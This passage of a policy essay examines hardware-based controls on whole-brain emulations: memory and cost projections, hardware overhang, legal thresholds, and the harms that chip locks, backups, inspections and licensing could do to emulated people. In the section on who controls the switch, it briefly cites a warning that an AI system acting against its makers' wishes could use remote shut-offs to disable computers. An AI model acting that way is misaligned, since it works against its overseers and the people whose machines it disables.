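The first two rows compare just two machines, twenty years apart, with different kinds of memory. Leading supercomputers also grew partly because governments bought more chips and electricity, which doesn't help a buyer with $500,000. The third row avoids that problem by using Epoch AI's figure for cost-effectiveness, but that figure measures arithmetic rather than memory. The last row, from Zanichelli and colleagues, matters to anyone who wants real-time speed. An emulation of the central size needs the memory bandwidth of 6,000 to 18,000 H100s, not far below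 the 20,000 it needs for storage, so bandwidth will become the limit if it keeps improving more slowly than capacity. Thirteen years is therefore too short for an emulation whose size depends on memory, and 23 to 30 years is a better guess, though still crude.

Small buyers currently face rising prices. DRAM makers' revenue and shipments imply that the price per gigabyte rose about 4.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That undoes 2.2 halvings, or nearly five years of progress at the supercomputers' rate. Epoch AI also reports that the hourly rental price of a data-centre graphics processor rose about 30 per cent in 2026. But shortages end, and prices could resume their long decline when new factories open.

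Slow emulations could become affordable sooner because they can use ordinary DRAM. The memory for one costs about $24 million today. Reaching $500,000 would take 5.6 halvings, or about 12 years if the price halves every 2.2 years. If DRAM first fell back to its price of a year ago, it would take 3.4 halvings from there, or seven to eight years. The servers to hold the memory would cost extra. Someone could therefore afford to question a stolen copy years before anyone could afford to put one to work.

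### Shrinking the emulation

Software could also shorten the wait by lowering *k*. The central estimate already assumes that a modeller can remove roughly the weakest half of the brain's synapses. Removing more would reduce memory almost in proportion, but it wouldn't reduce the computation for the neurons, which alone need about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in the detailed scenario. That requires at least about 2,300 H100s using 16-bit numbers, or 4,500 using 32-bit numbers. Going from 20,000 chips to 4,500 would save about five years of progress in memory, but the emulation would still be far too big for a small office.

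Distillation into a smaller neural network has no such minimum, because the smaller network need not simulate neurons or synapses. That makes it the most likely way to run an emulated worker on 15 H100s. Those chips hold 1.2 terabytes, enough for a network of about 600 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The full emulation's state takes up about 1.6 petabytes, more than a thousand times as much.

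How much of a person would survive that depends partly on what developers train on. If they can record the activity of each brain region, spike by spike, they get far more information per hour than if they record only what the emulated person says and does. In either case the network learns from what happened during the recording, so a memory that never came up leaves little or no trace, and the result resembles the language model trained on a person's diary. Running the full emulation longer would bring up more memories, but it would cost about $350 million in rent for each year of experience in real time.

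A pruned emulation keeps the original's mechanism and most of its strong connections, but nobody knows how its behaviour would drift over months. Even the strength of every synapse may not be enough to describe a brain. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) say a brain's state also includes ion concentrations, phosphorylation patterns (chemical tags that switch proteins on and off) and receptor densities. They propose using functional tests to guide decisions about what to leave out.

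Such tests barely exist. In ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, a model predicts 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish from 10 seconds of recording, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They also describe a standard from Sandberg and Bostrom, who suggested accepting any error smaller than the brain's own variation between repeats of the same trial. Once a full emulation existed, developers could apply that standard to a pruned or distilled copy by running the copy and the original on the same inputs. Checking whether the two still agreed after a year would require running the full emulation for a year.

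A thief who wants a password needs the actual memory, which a distilled copy may not have. But an employer who wants ten thousand competent workers may not care whether any of them is still the person whose brain supplied the training data. Distillation therefore mainly threatens limits on how many emulations run and on one owner's share of them. Regulators still have one chance to intervene, because whoever makes the distilled copy must first run the large emulation on a cluster of thousands of chips.

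### Hardware that is already waiting

The formula gives the number of emulations the hardware could hold. The actual number will be zero until someone builds the first one, and the longer that takes, the more hardware will be available to run emulations.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines this problem for AI. It responds to a common prediction that cheap processing power beyond the human brain's would arrive within a few decades, and human-level software within about two decades after that. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg says the outcome depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware does, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, so they can't run many copies, and growth is limited by how fast factories make more machines.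 If software arrives last, hardware will have kept improving, and the builders can run many copies, or much faster ones, almost at once. Sandberg calls the surplus computing power a "hardware overhang" and adds that the same applies to brain emulations if neuroscience turns out to be the slow part.

They argued that AI had gained little from a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970, but larger training runs have since produced enormous gains. Their argument about emulations does not depend on that claim, because it requires only that emulation be held back by something other than hardware.

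Sandberg later tried to estimate which piece would be missing. In Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a computer generated 100,000 possible futures from random assumptions. Each future drew a level of biological detail, centred on electrophysiology, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also drew a path for computer prices, a date within 30 years for the start of serious research, and the times needed for scanning and for neuroscience. The first emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

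*T* = max(*T*<sub>hardware</sub>, *T*<sub>scanning</sub>, *T*<sub>neuroscience</sub>)

| Historical data on computer prices | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Median arrival, if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee (main version) | 56% | 8% | 35% | 2064 |
| Nordhaus | 32% | 17% | 51% | 2059 |

With a plain exponential curve for computer prices, the median prediction moved to 2115 and hardware was generally the last to arrive. Sandberg says readers should take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses.

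The model is more useful for comparing what happens when hardware, scanning or neuroscience arrives last. Sandberg measured "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million could run on the day the first one works. The model's assumptions keep overshoot between 0.001 and 1 when hardware is last, but it can be far greater when scanning or neuroscience is last. The densest group of simulated futures had an overshoot below 1,000. The model also produced figures in the billions and higher, mostly where the brain turned out to be simple and the breakthrough came late. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those figures.

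Two of his assumptions now look wrong, and correcting them has opposite effects on when hardware would be ready. He assumed that hardware would have enough memory long before it had enough arithmetic, but memory is the limit in the 2025 and 2026 estimates. Memory improves more slowly, so hardware would take longer to become ready and the surplus would build up more slowly. He also centred his model on a level of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated would need 10²² FLOP/s, about 17,000 times the arithmetic in the central estimate. If the central estimate is right, the hardware for one emulation costs about $625 million, which is within his range of budgets, so scanning or neuroscience will come last. If emulations need the chemistry inside cells, hardware could still come last by decades.

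Costs also suggest that scanning is further behind. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging one mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that paying people to correct the automated tracing of its neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume. At the same price per cubic millimetre, imaging alone would cost $480 billion to $720 billion, around a thousand times as much as the chips. Better microscopes should cut the imaging cost. AI could quickly cut the cost of correcting the tracing, and software advances of that kind can arrive with little notice.

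The order in which the necessary technologies arrive also affects how much warning regulators get, a point the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes in *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers emulate a fly, then a mouse, and everyone can see that emulating a human only requires more machines. Sandberg warns that if neuroscience is the last obstacle, the breakthrough may come long after outsiders have concluded that the field is going nowhere. If scanning is the last obstacle, a few scanned brains might become the templates for many emulations, so copies of a single leaked file could make up much of the emulation population.

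For a rough idea of how much hardware might be waiting, suppose that the first emulation works in 2046 and that the world's stock of fast memory has by then grown as much as the leading supercomputer's memory did from 2004 to 2024. The same 1 per cent leak would hold 540 times as many emulations as today:

20 × 540 = 10,800

At the growth rate for arithmetic, the figure would be about 850,000. The stock of AI chips is now growing much faster than either rate, but that cannot last for twenty years. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output, and says there is no guarantee of rapid growth after that.

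Sandberg's 2010 summary suggested speeding up scanning and neuroscience so that emulations arrive while hardware is still scarce. That made more sense when hardware was the obstacle. If one emulation already fits on 20,000 chips, an earlier arrival would reduce the hardware surplus without removing it, and governments would have fewer years to register chips before emulations arrive.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

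A legal threshold can be set as a number of chips or an amount of capacity, and each has a different problem. A rule that exempted clusters of up to sixteen chips of any model would exempt more memory with each generation, until an exempt cluster could hold an emulation. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, while sixteen of the LX2 processors in China's LineShine supercomputer have 4.6 terabytes.

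A threshold in terabytes or FLOP/s avoids that problem, because an emulation with 1.6 petabytes of state will always exceed 1.28 terabytes. But ordinary machines keep growing towards the threshold. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world had 100,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since then, so a rule written then to catch only the largest site would now catch many. The American export rule of November 2026 sets its limit at the computing speed of about 760 H100s, which about 195 of Nvidia's average 2026 chips already match.

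The unit used to measure capacity can also become outdated. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which also matter to emulations. Emulation capacity may not have grown at the same rate as agent capacity, but the gap suggests that counting operations alone could be misleading.

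Lawmakers can revise a threshold, and California requires a yearly review of whether its AI definitions need updating. They could set the threshold as a fraction of the smallest emulation that anyone has shown to work. Revision helps only while emulations need more memory than ordinary servers have. Today an emulation of the central size needs 800 times the memory of a large server with 2 terabytes. If server memory doubled every 2.2 years, that gap would close in about 21 years, or in about 12 if better software reduced an emulation to 100 terabytes. After that, any limit low enough to cover an emulation would also cover ordinary servers, and a regulator would have to know what each one was running.

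## What harm could these controls do when the hardware runs people?

Sastry and colleagues list four unintended harms of governing AI through its hardware: lost privacy, leaked trade secrets, slower economic growth and concentrated power. They were considering ordinary software. A company that wrongly loses its chips loses time and money, and a court can award compensation afterwards. If the chips were running an emulation, the same mistake might kill someone.

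Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful one would be. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, takes the possibility seriously but cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons. Sandberg, whose 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations* started much of this discussion, expects neither agreement nor easy proof. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recommends assuming that emulated people have feelings and rights. Regulators would have little choice but to do the same, at least where the precautions are not burdensome.

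### Pausing a person and losing one

Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it always stops a person's experience and identity irreversibly. Stopping an emulation need not be irreversible, because someone can restart it from a saved copy. If the copy is old, the person loses the memories formed since then, which Sandberg calls a "partial death". The harm a control does therefore depends on how it stops the chips:

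| What the control does | What the emulated person loses | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the chips to a fiftieth of real time | Most contact with others, since a year outside lasts about a week for them | Not the time missed |
| Saves the emulation's state, then stops the chips | All contact until someone restarts the emulation | Not the time missed |
| Stops the chips without warning, with a backup an hour old | An hour of memories | Not the lost hour |
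| Stops the chips without warning, with no backup | Everything | No |

The worst outcome is that a lock suddenly shuts down an accelerator and destroys the emulation's latest state, because the chip's fast memory keeps its contents only while it has power. This is easy to avoid. If each chip can write one gigabyte per second to storage, saving its 80 gigabytes takes 80 seconds, and pausing for that long every hour would slow the emulation by about 2 per cent. A law could require hourly backups and a few minutes' warning before any lock takes effect. The warning would give a guilty owner time to save a copy and hide it, but most such owners would already have one. Each backup is also another copy of the person that someone could steal.

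Philosophers disagree about whether even a careful pause is harmless. Bostrom and Shulman compare emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and think that moving a consenting emulation between computers need not be wrong. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) argues that any temporary shutdown of brain activity ends the conscious self for good, even if the brain later restarts. It also describes people with severe hypothermia who had no pulse or brain activity and recovered without lasting complications. By its argument, those patients died and someone else woke up with their memories. Their doctors and families presumably thought the patients had survived, and a law that treated a pause as survivable would follow ordinary practice.

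Deleting one of several copies is harder to judge. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, because society loses a unique store of knowledge and experience. If other copies exist, he thinks deletion is at worst like property damage. But copies that have run separately for a year have different memories, and the deleted one may have wanted to go on living. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports that supporters of emulation are also divided. Some believe each copy becomes a distinct person at once, while others think identity lies in memories and would allow a copy to be deleted if its memories persist.

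The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, treats what a person loses when restored from a backup as a matter of degree. Restoring someone from a five-month-old backup resembles amnesia, but restoring a 35-year-old from a backup made at age five is much closer to death. He adds that destroying a person's backup wrongs them even if they never need it. Any rule that orders officials to delete illegal copies could therefore harm people, because an illegal copy might be someone's only recent backup.

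Officials could avoid these disputes by storing seized copies instead of deleting them. One copy of the central size, 1.6 petabytes, would fit on about fifty of the largest hard drives. But storage also makes it easy to detain someone forever, because a paused emulation, unlike a prisoner, costs almost nothing to hold and can't complain. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. Sandberg has also asked whether they should have a right to run in real time, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* Any power to pause an emulation would need a time limit and a duty to restart it afterwards.

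False alarms would be much more serious than they are for AI. Suppose that chips need a fresh licence every month, and that one renewal in 100,000 fails by mistake. An emulation that only just fits on its 20,000 chips needs all of them, so a single failure would stop it. The chance that at least one fails in a given month is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

The emulated person would lose consciousness about every five or six months because of clerical errors. Spare chips would help, and so would a rule that a failed renewal starts an inquiry instead of stopping the chip.

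### What an inspection would expose

Sastry and colleagues worry that reports on computing could reveal private information, because people now do so much on computers. An emulation's whole mind is in its computer's memory. An inspector would learn little by looking at that data, because nobody knows how to read a memory or an opinion off a list of synaptic strengths, but one who copied it would have a working copy of the person and could rent enough hardware to question it. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. They also think that running the same mind twice produces twice as much experience, so even testing a copy has a moral downside.

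Inspectors should therefore avoid taking copies, and a chip's signed attestation reports could give them several facts without one. It could show that:

- the program is on an approved list
- the starting file matches one that the person agreed to have run
- the emulation has run for a certain number of time steps
- the operator saved its state before shutting it down.

Even a file's fingerprint is sensitive, because it identifies the person. A regulator who collected fingerprints from every site would know where every copy of each person was running. Sastry and colleagues hope that new technology will let a regulator receive as little as one bit of information, showing only whether a computation followed the rules. They compare this to the "information barriers" that arms inspectors use to check a warhead without learning its design. For emulations, the chip would prove that its file was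 on the approved list without revealing which one. Sastry and colleagues say such methods need more research.

Inspectors can't tell from attestation how anyone is treating the emulated person. The same program and starting file could run a contented employee or a prisoner under interrogation, depending on what the emulation sees and hears. Inspectors could also require approval of the simulated surroundings, which might rule out a virtual torture chamber, but the owner could still make threats in conversation.

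Monitoring that seems harmless when applied to AI, such as the chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari use to detect training, could also reveal an emulation's mental state. Brain activity changes how hard the chips work, and the Digital Brain simulation took nearly twice as long when its neurons fired more often. The operator would probably put neighbouring neurons on the same chip for efficiency, so readings from every chip might resemble a continuous, coarse brain scan that shows when the person is asleep or perhaps agitated. The signal could be faint, because most of the arithmetic in the detailed scenario goes to updating neurons whether or not they fire. Regulators could reduce the risk by collecting only totals for a whole site, averaged over minutes.

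Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind as a more thorough inspector. It would have full access to the machine, report whether a crime was taking place, and then erase its memory of the inspection. If its source code were public, both sides could check how it worked. It could notice threats and mistreatment, which attestation would miss. But no one has built an inspector that could understand an emulation's inner state. If the inspector were itself conscious, erasing its memory after every visit would also be a partial death in Sandberg's sense.

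### Who controls the switch

Chomanski asks readers to imagine a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The child will carry an implant that lets one man, Balthasar, change its personality or kill it at any time. Accepting would be fine if everyone were perfectly just, and wrong if everyone were cruel. In the real world, whether to accept depends on what stops Balthasar from abusing his power. Balthasar stands for the creators of emulations, but Chomanski points out that the officials who police those creators are no more trustworthy. A government that could switch off any chip would have Balthasar's power over every emulation in its territory.

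Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies may capture a regulator, and that governments have often used central power to suppress dissent. A body that licensed emulations would also decide whose minds people may copy. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either regulate their production or give up "one person, one vote" in its present form. A licensing body would prevent others from mass-producing supporters, but could mass-produce its own. Its officials might also be emulations, who would not age or retire.

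Attackers could also target the switch. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, could use remote shut-offs to disable computers. If all emulations depended on the same type of lock, one flaw could threaten all of them at once. Bostrom and Shulman note that attackers would have more to gain than in an ordinary war, because replacing a digital population leaves its hardware intact for the conqueror to use.

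Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also focus on computer security. They conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners can enforce their rights to computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. A lock could help by making stolen chips useless, or hurt by giving thieves a single mechanism to break. They tentatively favour developing emulation openly, provided the computers running emulations can be kept secure. If the methods were open, control of hardware would be one of the few remaining barriers to running a leaked brain file, so a badly designed lock would make it easier both to steal computing time and to run leaked files.

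One response is to divide control of the switch among several parties. Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which chips start a large job only after several parties have signed it, and warn that this gives every party a veto. If an emulation's licence needed renewing, that veto would give each signatory the power of life and death over it. It would be safer to require everyone's signature to start a new copy, and several signatures to stop one that is already running. Unauthorised emulations would then take longer to stop, but this matters less than it would for dangerous AI, because the illegal copy is often the victim.

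Chomanski prefers a competitive system in which emulations would earn money, pay rival companies for protection, and leave any company or country that treated them badly. This would not work at present prices, because renting 20,000 H100s costs about $350 million a year, which hardly anyone earns. Hardware would have to become about a thousand times cheaper before a well-paid professional could afford the rent. Emulations could also leave only if another site had enough chips. And if owners rather than the emulated people chose the licensing authority, competition would reward the most lenient one.

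### Who pays when a licence is refused

Sastry and colleagues note that digital industries make up about 10 per cent of the American economy, and that they grew partly because people could use computers without asking permission. Requiring a licence to run emulations would burden few businesses now, because nobody runs any. Later, the main burden would fall on people who wanted to be emulated. If someone's brain had already been scanned, refusing a licence could mean they never woke up. A ceiling on emulated years would ration life as well as labour, and regulators would have to choose between running more people and running fewer people faster.

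Damaged early emulations could use up much of the allowance. Sandberg expects that flawed scans may produce brain-damaged emulations, whom researchers would have a duty to care for. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he foresees "a large number of emulation 'patients'" who need many resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Three such patients would fill nearly a third of a licensed site with room for ten emulations. Storing them until someone found a cure would free the chips, but Sandberg is unsure that this would be ethical.

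### The case for looking inside

Without any oversight, emulations could suffer undetected, because they have no neighbours or teachers to notice that something is wrong and a captor can cut their connection to the outside world. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison, mistreat, copy or murder digital minds entirely within a computer. They conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run such minds, including privately owned machines, and suggest an equivalent of child-protection services.

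Inspectors could not settle the matter by asking the emulation whether it is content. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent can be engineered, and that an owner could find one unusually compliant person and make thousands of copies. Inspectors would need to know how the emulated person came to agree and how many copies there were, and counting the copies would mean counting hardware again.

How intrusive it would be to protect emulated people depends on how much hardware an emulation needs. If one needs 20,000 H100s, a register of large clusters would cover nearly all the hardware that could run a person, and Bostrom and Shulman's demand would be compatible with Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small computers alone. If 15 H100s are enough, or once ordinary servers can run an emulation, the demand and the advice conflict, and protecting emulated people would mean searching small offices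 and eventually homes.

Chomanski doubts that a central agency would do much good. He cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Those findings are a good reason not to expect much from an emulation agency, although a captive emulation, unlike most children, may have no one else around. His own alternative also needs some oversight, since he suggests that protection companies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use, as a government would.

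### Which safeguards would help

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for governing AI through hardware. All of them carry over, some with changes:

| Safeguard proposed for AI | How it would work for emulations |
|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI computing | Protects privacy for as long as an emulation needs a large cluster |
| Use methods that preserve privacy | Essential, because copying the data means copying the person |
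| Control in advance only where later penalties are inadequate | Fits the making of new copies; stopping a running one needs a stronger justification |
| Review the rules at least once a year | May be too slow, since an emulation at five times real time lives five years between reviews |
| Provide legal safeguards, such as court review, public reports and protection for whistleblowers | Works only if emulated people, or someone acting for them, can go to court |

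Legal standing matters most, because without it the other safeguards depend on the regulator's goodwill. If the law treats an emulation as its owner's software, only the owner can appeal against a shutdown, and the owner may be the person mistreating it. Even with full rights, a paused person can't file a case, so courts could require a hearing before any non-emergency pause. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages, though he admits this might give them a financial interest in abuse. The same rule could protect people who are paused or cut off.

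Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, proposes strict privacy for emulations and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is "in a sense their physical bodies". He adds that encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. Ownership would make it harder to confiscate an emulation's chips as if they were office equipment. Encryption is riskier because it would hide a kidnapped copy as effectively as a free one, so the hardware would have to let inspectors confirm the few signed facts while keeping everything else sealed.
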